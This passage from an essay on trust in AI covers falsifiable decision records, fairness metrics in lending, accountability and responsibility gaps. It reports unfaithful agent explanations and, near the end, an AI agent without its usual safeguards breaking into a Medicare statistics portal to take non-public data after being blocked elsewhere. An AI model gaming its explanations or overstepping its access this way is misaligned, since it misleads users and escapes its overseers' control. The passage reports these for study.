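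His proposal is that every important choice should come with the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, in a form that somebody else can test. Suppose an applicant's agent compares three lenders and recommends lender B. Under the format Lumbroso suggests, its record would have five parts:

1. **Options:** lenders A, B and C.
2. **Recommendation:** B.
3. **Rationale:** she plans to repay early, and B charges no fee for that.
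4. **Confidence:** fairly high, although B's fees may have changed.
5. **Falsifier:** if she meant to keep the loan for the full five years, A's lower interest rate would make it the better choice.

To test the record, a second person or model reads it and predicts what the agent would do if the applicant kept the loan for five years. Someone then gives the same agent the original and altered requests without showing it the record. If it recommends B both times, the stated reason may not have determined the recommendation. Testers can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. If that changes the recommendation, the agent may be using a factor it did not mention, or it may just be inconsistent.

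The falsifier is easy to get wrong. Lumbroso checked ten from his own projects, and all ten stated what a mistake would cost instead of what would change the decision. For example, "If B is wrong, switching will cost $300" doesn't give the applicant anything to test.

This is a promising answer to the problem of unfaithful explanations, because it compares what the agent writes with what it does, without trying to read its internal processes. But Lumbroso has not yet run the test, and his examples come mostly from his own work. A record can also pass the test and still mislead the applicant. The agent might really have chosen B for its supposed lack of fees when B charges them, so she would still need to check B's terms.

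### Whether full understanding leaves anything to trust

Atf and Lewis suggest that trust can be seen as a decision to rely on something one cannot fully understand, predict or control. It seems to follow that a complete explanation would end trust, because a person who understood everything would have no uncertainty left.

The officer with the printed card understands the model well enough to work out every score by hand, so he no longer needs to trust the software's arithmetic. But he is mostly uncertain about whether borrowers will repay, and he can't tell that from an applicant's score of 16%. He still depends on the points having come from borrowers like her, on her income records being correct, and on the economy not having changed too much since the lender collected its data.

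The argument is sound when understanding lets a person check what she would otherwise have to trust. Someone who has added up a column of figures herself doesn't need to trust the calculator's total. Few uses of machine learning are like this, because people want predictions when they cannot yet check the answer.

The applicant must take even more on trust. Even if she memorized the card, she would still be vulnerable to a lender that misrecords her payments or lowers its threshold from 20% to 15% without telling her.

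### Whether a good record is enough without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. If a good record justifies trust in a medicine, it might also justify trust in a model that nobody understands. Durán and Formanek's account of reliable processes supports this view, as does the work of Ghassemi and colleagues. Atf and Lewis cite the latter as calling it "a false hope" that current explanation methods will help doctors with decisions about individual patients.

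Loan models compare less favourably with medicines than it first appears. In a drug trial, researchers also follow patients who did not get the drug, while a lender cannot learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lenders also retrain their models, whereas aspirin stays the same from year to year. And a medicine comes with a leaflet that lists who should not take it. Patients may not need to know how a drug works, but they need to know when it is dangerous, and they cannot learn that from an overall success rate.

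Knowing how something works also helps in cases where it has no track record yet. A doctor who knows that the liver breaks down a certain drug can be careful with patients who have liver disease, even if no trial included them. Similarly, an officer who reads on the card that irregular income adds 7 points can suspect a problem with self-employed applicants before the lender has lent to any.

People may also want an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Parliamentary Office describes a citizens' jury of 36 people, run by the UK's data protection regulator. The jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, where they valued accuracy more than explanation. One of their healthcare examples was diagnosing a stroke, where the patient mainly needs the right treatment. A refused loan applicant is probably more like a rejected job candidate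 than a stroke patient. She can correct a mistake in her records, pay off a debt or make a complaint only if she knows what counted against her.

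## Fairness and trust

An applicant who is refused a loan may know what counted against her and still wonder whether the lender would have approved a similar applicant from another group. People disagree about what fairness requires of a lender. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Statistics can measure parts of it, but the main measures conflict, so the same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

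### Criteria for a fair model

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. The groups might differ in race, sex or age. In group A 50% of applicants would default, compared with 20% in group B. The model flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses them all.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, would repay | 100 | 40 |
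| Not flagged, would default | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 400 | 760 |

Three common criteria compare the groups:

- **Equal selection rates** (*statistical parity*). The lender should refuse the same share of each group. It refuses 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the model fails.
- **Equal meaning of a prediction** (*predictive parity*). A flag should be right equally often in each group. It is right for 400 of 500 people in group A and 160 of 200 in group B, which is 80% in both, so the model passes.
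- **Equal error rates** (*error rate balance*). The model should miss the same share of defaulters in each group and wrongly flag the same share of creditworthy people. It misses 20% of defaulters in both groups. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 creditworthy people in group A (20%) and only 40 of the 800 in group B (5%), so it fails.

*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. For example, applicants who score 23% should default at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the people above the threshold may have higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

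*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups, and requires that similar applicants get similar scores. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, note that individual fairness is less popular in practice because it is harder to achieve and justify. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide which differences between people matter. If irregular income is judged to matter, the lender can score a freelancer as riskier than an employee with the same annual income and still claim to treat similar people alike.

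### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova derives the conflict from an identity that holds for any model. Let *p* be the default rate in a group, PPV the share of flags that are right, FNR the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR the share of creditworthy people it wrongly flags. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity comes from counting the people the model flags. The model correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the share of creditworthy people who are wrongly flagged.

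In group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. A better algorithm could not avoid this difference if, in both groups, its flags were right 80% of the time and it caught 80% of defaulters.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They require the scores to be calibrated, and they require both groups to have the same average score among people who would repay (*x*) and the same average score among people who would default (*y*). Calibrated scores must add up to the number of defaults in each group, so 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 for group A and 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the model would have to predict every case perfectly.

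A model can therefore satisfy both equal meaning and equal error rates only if prediction is perfect or the groups default equally often. Even a perfect model would have unequal selection rates, since it would reject 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

The lender could equalise the error rates by wrongly flagging 160 creditworthy people in group B instead of 40. A flag in group B would then be right only half the time. Another 120 good applicants would lose their loans, and nobody in group A would gain anything.

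This conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova shows that the two findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The tool actually missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

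The recorded rates may also be misleading. Tong and colleagues mention unrepresentative samples, unobserved crimes and uneven policing as possible reasons for differences in these rates. Similarly, a group may default more often partly because it has always paid higher interest.

### The lender's contract and the applicant's

Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract helps explain what these criteria mean for trust. The lender wants a flag to mean the same thing whoever the applicant is. The model satisfies this contract, so a lender that has checked the figures can have warranted trust in it. An applicant in group A who would repay wants the same chance of a loan as a creditworthy applicant in group B. The model is four times as likely to refuse her, which violates this second contract, so the same figures can warrant her distrust.

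The statement "a fair model can be trusted" is therefore incomplete until it specifies who trusts the model and to do what.

The harm done by a wrong flag also depends on how the lender uses it. Chouldechova shows that if people rated high-risk receive a heavier penalty, the gap in average penalty between innocent people in two groups equals the difference in penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Suppose the lender charges flagged applicants 18% interest instead of refusing them, and charges everyone else 8%. Creditworthy people would pay 10% on average in group A and 8.5% in group B, a gap of (18 − 8) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 percentage points. If the lender only used the flags to offer free budgeting advice, a wrong flag would do little harm.

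### What people perceive as fair

A model can meet a statistical criterion and still seem unfair to the people it affects. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of justice that people judge. *Distributive* justice concerns who gets what. *Procedural* justice concerns whether the process is consistent, impartial and open. *Interactional* justice concerns whether people receive respect and an adequate explanation. Statistical criteria mostly concern distribution, so a lender could equalise its error rates and still ignore complaints.

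Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people compare a system with their own picture of how it works, which may be wrong. An applicant who believes that a model uses her postcode may think the model is unfair even if it does not use the postcode. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers plan to interview people about a real system.

People do not always want equal results. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. They tended to think it fairer to keep the difference when the separate models differed in accuracy. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models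 were equally accurate, or when they had no information about differences between them.

The participants came mostly from technical mailing lists and data-science groups, and none were patients whose own diagnosis depended on the answer. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of unequal training data. According to its abstract, participants accepted differences more readily when those differences matched the imbalance in the data, but according to its introduction, they accepted them less readily.

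### Why people value a fair procedure

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) contrasts two explanations, both from research on organisations, of why people care about procedure. Thibaut and Walker thought people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. Lind and Tyler thought a procedure also shows people whether an authority respects them. The second explanation has support from Folger, who found in 1977 that having a say could reduce people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind and colleagues later found that people thought a decision fairer if they had a say, even when it came too late to change anything. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, which suggests that rejected applicants will care about it more than successful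 ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the two explanations on 1,919 American job seekers. Each person made eight choices between two imaginary AI hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
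| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask for a human review | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that people did not value an appeal significantly more when the error rate was higher, and their test gave evidence against any change larger than 3 points. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, its value should rise with the error rate. An appeal that they expect to reverse half of all wrongful rejections would save 5 qualified applicants in 100 when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. Each percentage point of error changed people's choices by about 1.4 points, so the value of that appeal should rise by about 14 points.

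This is good evidence that people want more from an appeal than fewer mistakes, but it does not show what else they want. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, people may doubt that appeals work at a company that makes many mistakes. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The choices were hypothetical, appeals cost nothing, and the experiment measured preference, not trust.

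The value of human involvement seems to depend on what the human does. In *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues studied 267 people's reactions to a loan-approval system. Explanations made the information people received seem fairer, and a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight improved perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues, who got a different result, suggest that this is partly because the human in their systems made the decision rather than supervising it.

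### Whether perceived fairness affects trust

People who think a decision is fair usually also trust whoever made it. In the pilot study of loan decisions in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, the perceived trustworthiness of the decision-maker had a correlation of 0.78 with the perceived fairness of the procedure and 0.72 with the perceived fairness of the information people received. These correlations are very strong, but someone who likes a lender may rate it highly on everything.

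An older experiment, Lee's (2018) *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, has a similar problem. Each of its 228 participants read a description of a workplace decision, which involved one of four tasks and was made by either a human manager or an algorithm, then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

| Task | Fairness: human | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: human | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
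| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing whom to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating customer-service calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences between human and algorithm were significant only for interviews and evaluations. Lee had expected people to find algorithms fairer at these tasks because these tasks leave more room for human bias, but people found algorithms less fair. Many said that an algorithm could not recognise a good candidate or judge a tone of voice. Scheduling scored poorly whoever did it, largely because the worker got only a few hours' notice.

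Ratings of fairness and trust rose and fell together, but Lee varied who made the decision, not how fair the decision was. A belief that algorithms are bad at judging people could have lowered both ratings. Lee collected the answers in 2016, and people who now use language models every day may think differently about what algorithms can do.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They told 1,193 Americans about an algorithm that helped with either hiring or bail decisions. Some read that it treated people equally regardless of group, some that it favoured historically privileged groups, and some that it favoured historically marginalised ones. The rest read nothing about how it treated groups.

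In both hiring and bail decisions, participants trusted an algorithm that treated people equally more than one that favoured the privileged. In hiring, learning that the algorithm favoured the privileged lowered trust compared with learning nothing. Learning that it treated people equally raised its ratings for fairness and support, but Lima and colleagues report no significant rise in trust. Participants may already have expected equal treatment. If so, a lender might gain less trust by announcing that it is fair than it would lose by being exposed as unfair.

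In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In bail decisions, participants who were not white trusted it more than white participants did. Reading about historical discrimination beforehand made no significant difference. A lender that lowered its threshold for a disadvantaged group could therefore gain the trust of some applicants and lose that of others.

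Information about an AI's fairness may affect people's trust in it more than their reliance on it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations could still have changed the cases in which people agreed with the AI.

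Most of these participants were American. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a review that found that almost all the data on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness came from Western democracies.

### Whether applicants can judge a model's fairness

Knowles and colleagues point out that an applicant can hardly assess the model itself. She can also learn almost nothing about error rates in two groups from the one decision she sees. People's own results also bias their judgement of fairness. *I think this is fair* (2025) did not tell participants how a credit model had rated them, because earlier work had found that people think an AI system fairer when it favours them.

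Those participants had no special expertise, but they managed to assess the model. They chose which features mattered, picked or invented a criterion for each, and decided how large a deviation to allow. This took nearly two hours on average, with a researcher present. With enough help, people can therefore say what they consider fair, but few loan applicants will ever have the data or the time to assess a model this way.

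Even the lender cannot easily measure its error rates, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could learn this by lending to a random sample of flagged applicants. Of 100 such borrowers, 80 would default, so if a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000, the lender would lose about $300,000. Selection rates are much cheaper to measure, so lenders have a reason to report them whether or not they are the right measure.

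### When a fairness metric misleads

A lender can choose whichever fairness criterion its model meets. In the example with groups A and B, it could truthfully advertise that a flag is right equally often in both groups. A creditworthy applicant in group A might conclude from this that she has the same chance as anyone else, but her trust would be unwarranted.

A figure can also hide unfairness within groups. Suppose that equal numbers of creditworthy people fall into four categories, and the model wrongly refuses these shares of them:

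| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who compared women with men, and then salaried with self-employed people, would find no difference in how often each group was refused loans it would have repaid. But self-employed women would still be three times as likely as salaried women to be refused such a loan.

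Knowles and colleagues report a concern among fairness researchers that audits may create unwarranted trust and that statistical metrics may discourage people from examining deeper inequalities. Efforts to make a dataset more representative can likewise give a system authority it may not deserve. An applicant's trust in a fairness certificate is warranted only if the certifier would have refused to certify a model that treated people like her unfairly.

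### Three views of how fairness relates to trust

Toreini and colleagues treat fairness as one of the properties that justify trust in a system. This view suits a regulator, who can choose a fairness criterion, require it and test for it. But meeting the criterion is never enough by itself to justify trust. A model that refused 35% of loan applicants at random would have the same selection and error rates in both groups, but there would be no reason to trust it to predict who will repay.

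Fair treatment can also be evidence of a lender's intentions. Lindermayr and colleagues draw on Lind's *fairness heuristic theory*, in which people who cannot tell whether an authority will exploit them use its fairness as a shortcut. This probably applies to many applicants, since they can't observe benevolence or integrity directly. Fair treatment is better evidence when it costs the lender more, so voluntarily having a person reread every refused application is better evidence than a polite letter, which costs nothing. Good intentions do not guarantee equal error rates, because a well-meaning lender may not know that its model refuses creditworthy people four times as often in one group as in the other.

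On another view, people are owed fairness whether or not they trust anyone. Someone who distrusts every lender but has to borrow from one is still entitled to a fair decision. People do deal with systems they do not accept. In Wang and colleagues' study, 7.8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Finding that a fair procedure did not increase applicants' trust would not give a lender a reason to drop it.

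This last view gives the best account of why fairness matters, and the regulator's approach depends on it. A regulator has reason to make non-discrimination part of a model's contract only because applicants are already entitled to it. Treating fairness mainly as a way to gain trust gets this backwards, and would favour whichever measures applicants notice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers valued a bias audit least of the safeguards, although it was the only one designed to find out whether the system treated groups differently.

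## Accountability, responsibility and trust

A bias audit can show that a lender's model wrongly refuses one group far more often than another, but the lender may ignore the result unless somebody can make it respond. Accountability gives somebody this power. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The paper is about public bodies in Europe, but its definition also fits a lender.

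### What accountability requires

Suppose a regulator asks why the lender's model refuses so many self-employed people.

| Part | In the loan case | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender | Nobody to question |
| Forum | The regulator | A statement addressed to no one in particular |
| Duty to explain and justify | The law obliges the lender to give its reasons | A favour that the lender can withdraw |
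| Questions and judgement | The regulator can demand error rates for each group and call them unacceptable | A press release |
| Possible consequences | A fine, an order to withdraw the model, or bad publicity | A report that the lender can ignore |

The consequences have to be possible, but the forum need not impose them every time, or impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot give an organisation orders, but they can expose a failure so that parliament can put pressure on whoever is in charge.

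Accountability means having to answer to someone for what one has already done. Openness alone is not enough, because a lender can publish its error rates without having to answer to anyone. Consulting customers about a new model isn't accountability either, because it happens before the lender acts. But expecting to be questioned later can change what people do beforehand. A manager who expects to explain the figures for self-employed applicants has a reason to test the model on those applicants first.

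An applicant who asks the lender for its reasons is only partly a forum. She can question and judge the lender, but her judgement has little consequence for it unless a court, an ombudsman or the regulator takes up her complaint.

It can also be hard to identify the actor. A credit bureau supplied the records, a vendor trained the model, a manager set the threshold and an officer signed the refusal. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands* and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, hold every member answerable for everything, or judge each person by what they contributed. Judging individual contributions is the fairest way to assign blame, but holding the organisation to account serves the applicant better, because she can complain without first working out who did what.

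### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things when a lender wrongly refuses someone a loan. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates role, causal and moral responsibility, and legal liability is a fourth.

- **Role responsibility** is a duty that comes with a position. The officer's job includes reading the file.
- **Causal responsibility** means having played a part in what happened. A clerk who mistyped an income has it, and so does the model.
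- **Moral responsibility** means being a proper target for praise or blame. It requires causal involvement, the ability to weigh up a decision, and knowledge of the relevant facts, including facts one ought to have known.
- **Liability** means that the law can punish someone or make them pay. Under strict liability, it can do so even if they took every reasonable precaution.

A lender can be accountable without being to blame. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because a credit bureau sent it another person's bad debts under the applicant's name, and no reasonable check would have caught the mix-up. The lender still has to explain the refusal to the regulator and correct it.

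A person can also be responsible without being accountable. A developer notices that the training records contain almost no self-employed borrowers, says nothing because the deadline is close, and later moves to another company. He deserves some of the blame for the loan refusals that follow. But if his new employer does not care and no court or professional body will hear the case, he is accountable to nobody. A doctor who made a comparable mistake might have to appear before a disciplinary tribunal.

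### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn while in use can create cases where nobody is to blame. On this view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by setting out what the machine will do. If a user burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

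Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted what the system would learn in that building. The error doesn't show bad workmanship either, because anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

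A loan model would raise the same problem if it kept updating after every repayment and eventually began to reject applications made after midnight, a rule that nobody wrote or wanted. The problem is smaller if the lender trains the model once and tests it before use, because the developers then have a chance to find the pattern.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might still be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings. This concession is bigger than it seems, because it shifts the question from whether anyone could foresee a particular error to whether anyone should have released a machine that makes errors of that kind.

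*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a similar shift to deny the gap. A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but she knew the risk and chose to drive, so she is responsible. In the same way, a lender that lets its model keep learning knows that the model may come to refuse good applicants for bad reasons. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

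How much of the gap remains depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The lender could foresee that its model might treat some people unfairly, but not that these would be people who apply at night. If it is enough to foresee harm in such general terms, almost all harm is foreseeable. The epilepsy case doesn't settle how specific the foresight must be, because the driver could foresee fairly precisely what might go wrong.

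Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener means *answerability*, a duty to explain and justify oneself. People have this duty if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but he would show disrespect if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers and owner may each be fully answerable, because the involvement of others does not excuse any of them.

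This is convincing about what people owe one another after an accident, but it may not help the refused applicant much. She could be entitled to answers from a dozen people, and each could tell her that they had done their best. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many answerable people is hard in practice. The lender could answer on behalf of them all, which is a reason to hold organisations to account even when individuals are also answerable.

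### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has run several problems together.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The model learns a harmful pattern that nobody could reasonably have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | An officer cannot tell an applicant why the score was so high |
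| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A state loan scheme buys its model from a company that keeps the workings secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to act on it | Developers regard unfair refusals as the lender's problem |

Matthias was writing mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, because many people contributed to each decision. Learning systems make these gaps worse because they are harder to predict and explain.

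Dividing the problem also shows why a single remedy is unlikely to work. A clearer explanation might help the officer talk to the applicant, but it would not make the developers care about refusals. Strict liability might get the applicant compensation without anyone finding out what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in one technical or legal fix "solutionism". They would rather design the technology and the organisation around it together, so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and the people in it can control it. They acknowledge that this outline still needs detail.

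Other philosophers accept that there is a gap but worry less about it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet established what counts as reasonable care in building AI.

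As *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds, a programmer can often stop an error from recurring without anyone being punished, but the company has to want to make the repair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Matthias's later view, according to The Irish Times (2023), is that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On that view, the main difficulty is finding a forum powerful enough to impose consequences.

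### Whether accountability produces trust

Accountability can give a lender a reason to behave well. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which people acted more trustworthily when they knew they would have to account for their actions.

The reason is stronger the more likely the lender is to get caught. Suppose it could make an extra $2 million by using a model it knows to be unfair, but would have to pay a $10 million fine if the regulator found out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the lender expects to gain 2 − 10*p* million dollars by cheating, which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.2. It expects to lose $1 million if the chance is 30%, but to gain $1 million if the chance is 10%. So an applicant who knows only the size of the fine can't tell whether it protects her.

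As long as the regulator is competent, deterrence-based trust is enough for her, and she need not believe anything good about the lender.

Accountability can also show good faith when the lender accepts it voluntarily. If a lender invites an auditor to examine its model and publish the findings, applicants gain some evidence of its good intentions, because a lender that knew its model was unfair would be less likely to take that risk. Once the law requires every lender to do the same, the audit may still expose a bad model, but agreeing to it no longer distinguishes honest lenders. Stronger rules may therefore make lenders more trustworthy but also make it harder for any one of them to show its good intentions.

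Accountability that works will sometimes lower trust. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that exchanging questions and reasons reinforces trust, which is plausible when the reasons are good. But if a regulator asks how the lender tested its model and learns that self-employed people were never included in the tests, the regulator has received a proper account and should trust the lender less.

### Trust in the institutions that oversee AI

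In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that members of the public need assurance from expert auditors with the authority to enforce their decisions, and do not need to trust individual AI systems.

The argument starts with people like the applicant, who cannot assess a model, may not know about it and can rarely refuse it. There are also too many AI systems for people to assess each one. In other areas, people deal with this problem by trusting a system of rules and safeguards, as patients do when they let a stranger in a white coat examine them.

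Knowles and Richards call the equivalent system for AI "AI-as-an-institution". It includes the rules that companies must follow and the resources for enforcing them. Borrowing from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say that people judge such a system on three things:

- **Shared meanings.** People can tell what counts as a sign of trustworthy AI. A certificate is useless if every company awards itself a different one.
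- **Norms.** The rules are visible, and those who break them suffer for it.
- **Power.** Inspectors can act against companies, and the system places checks on the inspectors too.

Documentation is central to the proposal. Developers would record how they built and tested a model, in a form that auditors could compare with legal standards. Published decisions about earlier models would serve as precedents, much as court cases do. The public would not have to read any of this. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a model's workings to the public could reduce trust, because people might infer that they have to check the model themselves. They still want people to be able to challenge AI in court.

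This suits the applicant better than the officer, who can learn from daily use when the model fails.

The theory has not been tested by experiment. It claims that public distrust has little to do with understanding and much to do with missing safeguards. Researchers could test this by telling some people how a model works and others who inspects it, then comparing their trust. The theory also shifts the question of whether trust is warranted from the model to the institution that oversees it. If people judge the institution by its visible signs, a regulator that publicises a few fines but inspects almost nobody could win trust it does not deserve.

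### Labels, audits and human oversight

A certification label is one such sign, and its value depends on which models fail to get it. Suppose 70 of 100 loan models are sound.

| Certifier | Sound models it certifies | Unsound models it certifies | Share of certified models that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 95% |
| Lenient | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% |

Without a label, an applicant has a 70% chance of meeting a sound model. The lenient certifier's label raises this chance by only about 2 percentage points, while the strict certifier's label raises it by 25. If the two labels look alike, she has no reason to trust one more than the other.

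The public does not seem to value safeguards according to how much they reveal. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment cared much less about a bias audit than about having a human take part in the decision.

People may also expect too much from human oversight. If loan officers overrode wrong advice as seldom as the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did, about six in ten of the model's errors would get through, even at a lender that truthfully advertised "a person checks every decision". Applicants would have better grounds for trust if the lender published how often its officers catch mistakes. A regulator could measure this by slipping files with known errors into the officers' work.

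### Whether calling a model trustworthy shifts responsibility

Ryan, who argues that people can only rely on AI, also fears that the phrase "trustworthy AI" lets companies off the hook. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. To call something trustworthy is to treat it as a party that could let people down.
2. When it does let them down, they will direct their complaint at it.
3. A model cannot explain itself to a forum, feel blame or pay compensation.
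4. So the complaint reaches nobody, and the people who built and used the model escape.

Some work supports the idea that people use technology in this way. Knowles and colleagues cite work on officials who face public distrust and turn to AI for "making decisions without seeming to decide". Knowles and Richards add that marketing often presents AI as thinking or working like magic, which makes it seem beyond its developers' control. A bank employee who tells an applicant that "the system said no" also avoids seeming to decide, without calling the system "trustworthy".

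The second step is weak, since people who trust a smoke alarm still blame its manufacturer when it fails. People can trust a model and the organization that uses it at the same time. A loan applicant, for example, can trust a score to be accurate and trust the lender to correct it when it isn't. Calling a model trustworthy may even create responsibility. If a lender tells the regulator that its model is trustworthy for self-employed applicants, the regulator can test that claim and hold the lender to it.

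Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether someone is named as answerable for the claim. "This model is trustworthy" encourages diversion when nobody is named. Applicants know whom to hold to a claim such as "We have tested this model on 5,000 self-employed applicants and will compensate anyone it wrongly refuses", so that claim does not encourage diversion.

Making AI systems legal persons would go further than calling them trustworthy. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Companies are a partial counterexample, since a refused loan applicant can sue a bank because it is a legal person. But a bank has money that its managers want to keep. If the law made the loan model the defendant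 instead, the applicant might win against something that owned nothing, while the bank kept its profits. The Pope's worry is therefore strongest for proposals that would let an AI system's liability replace its owner's.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI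 later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
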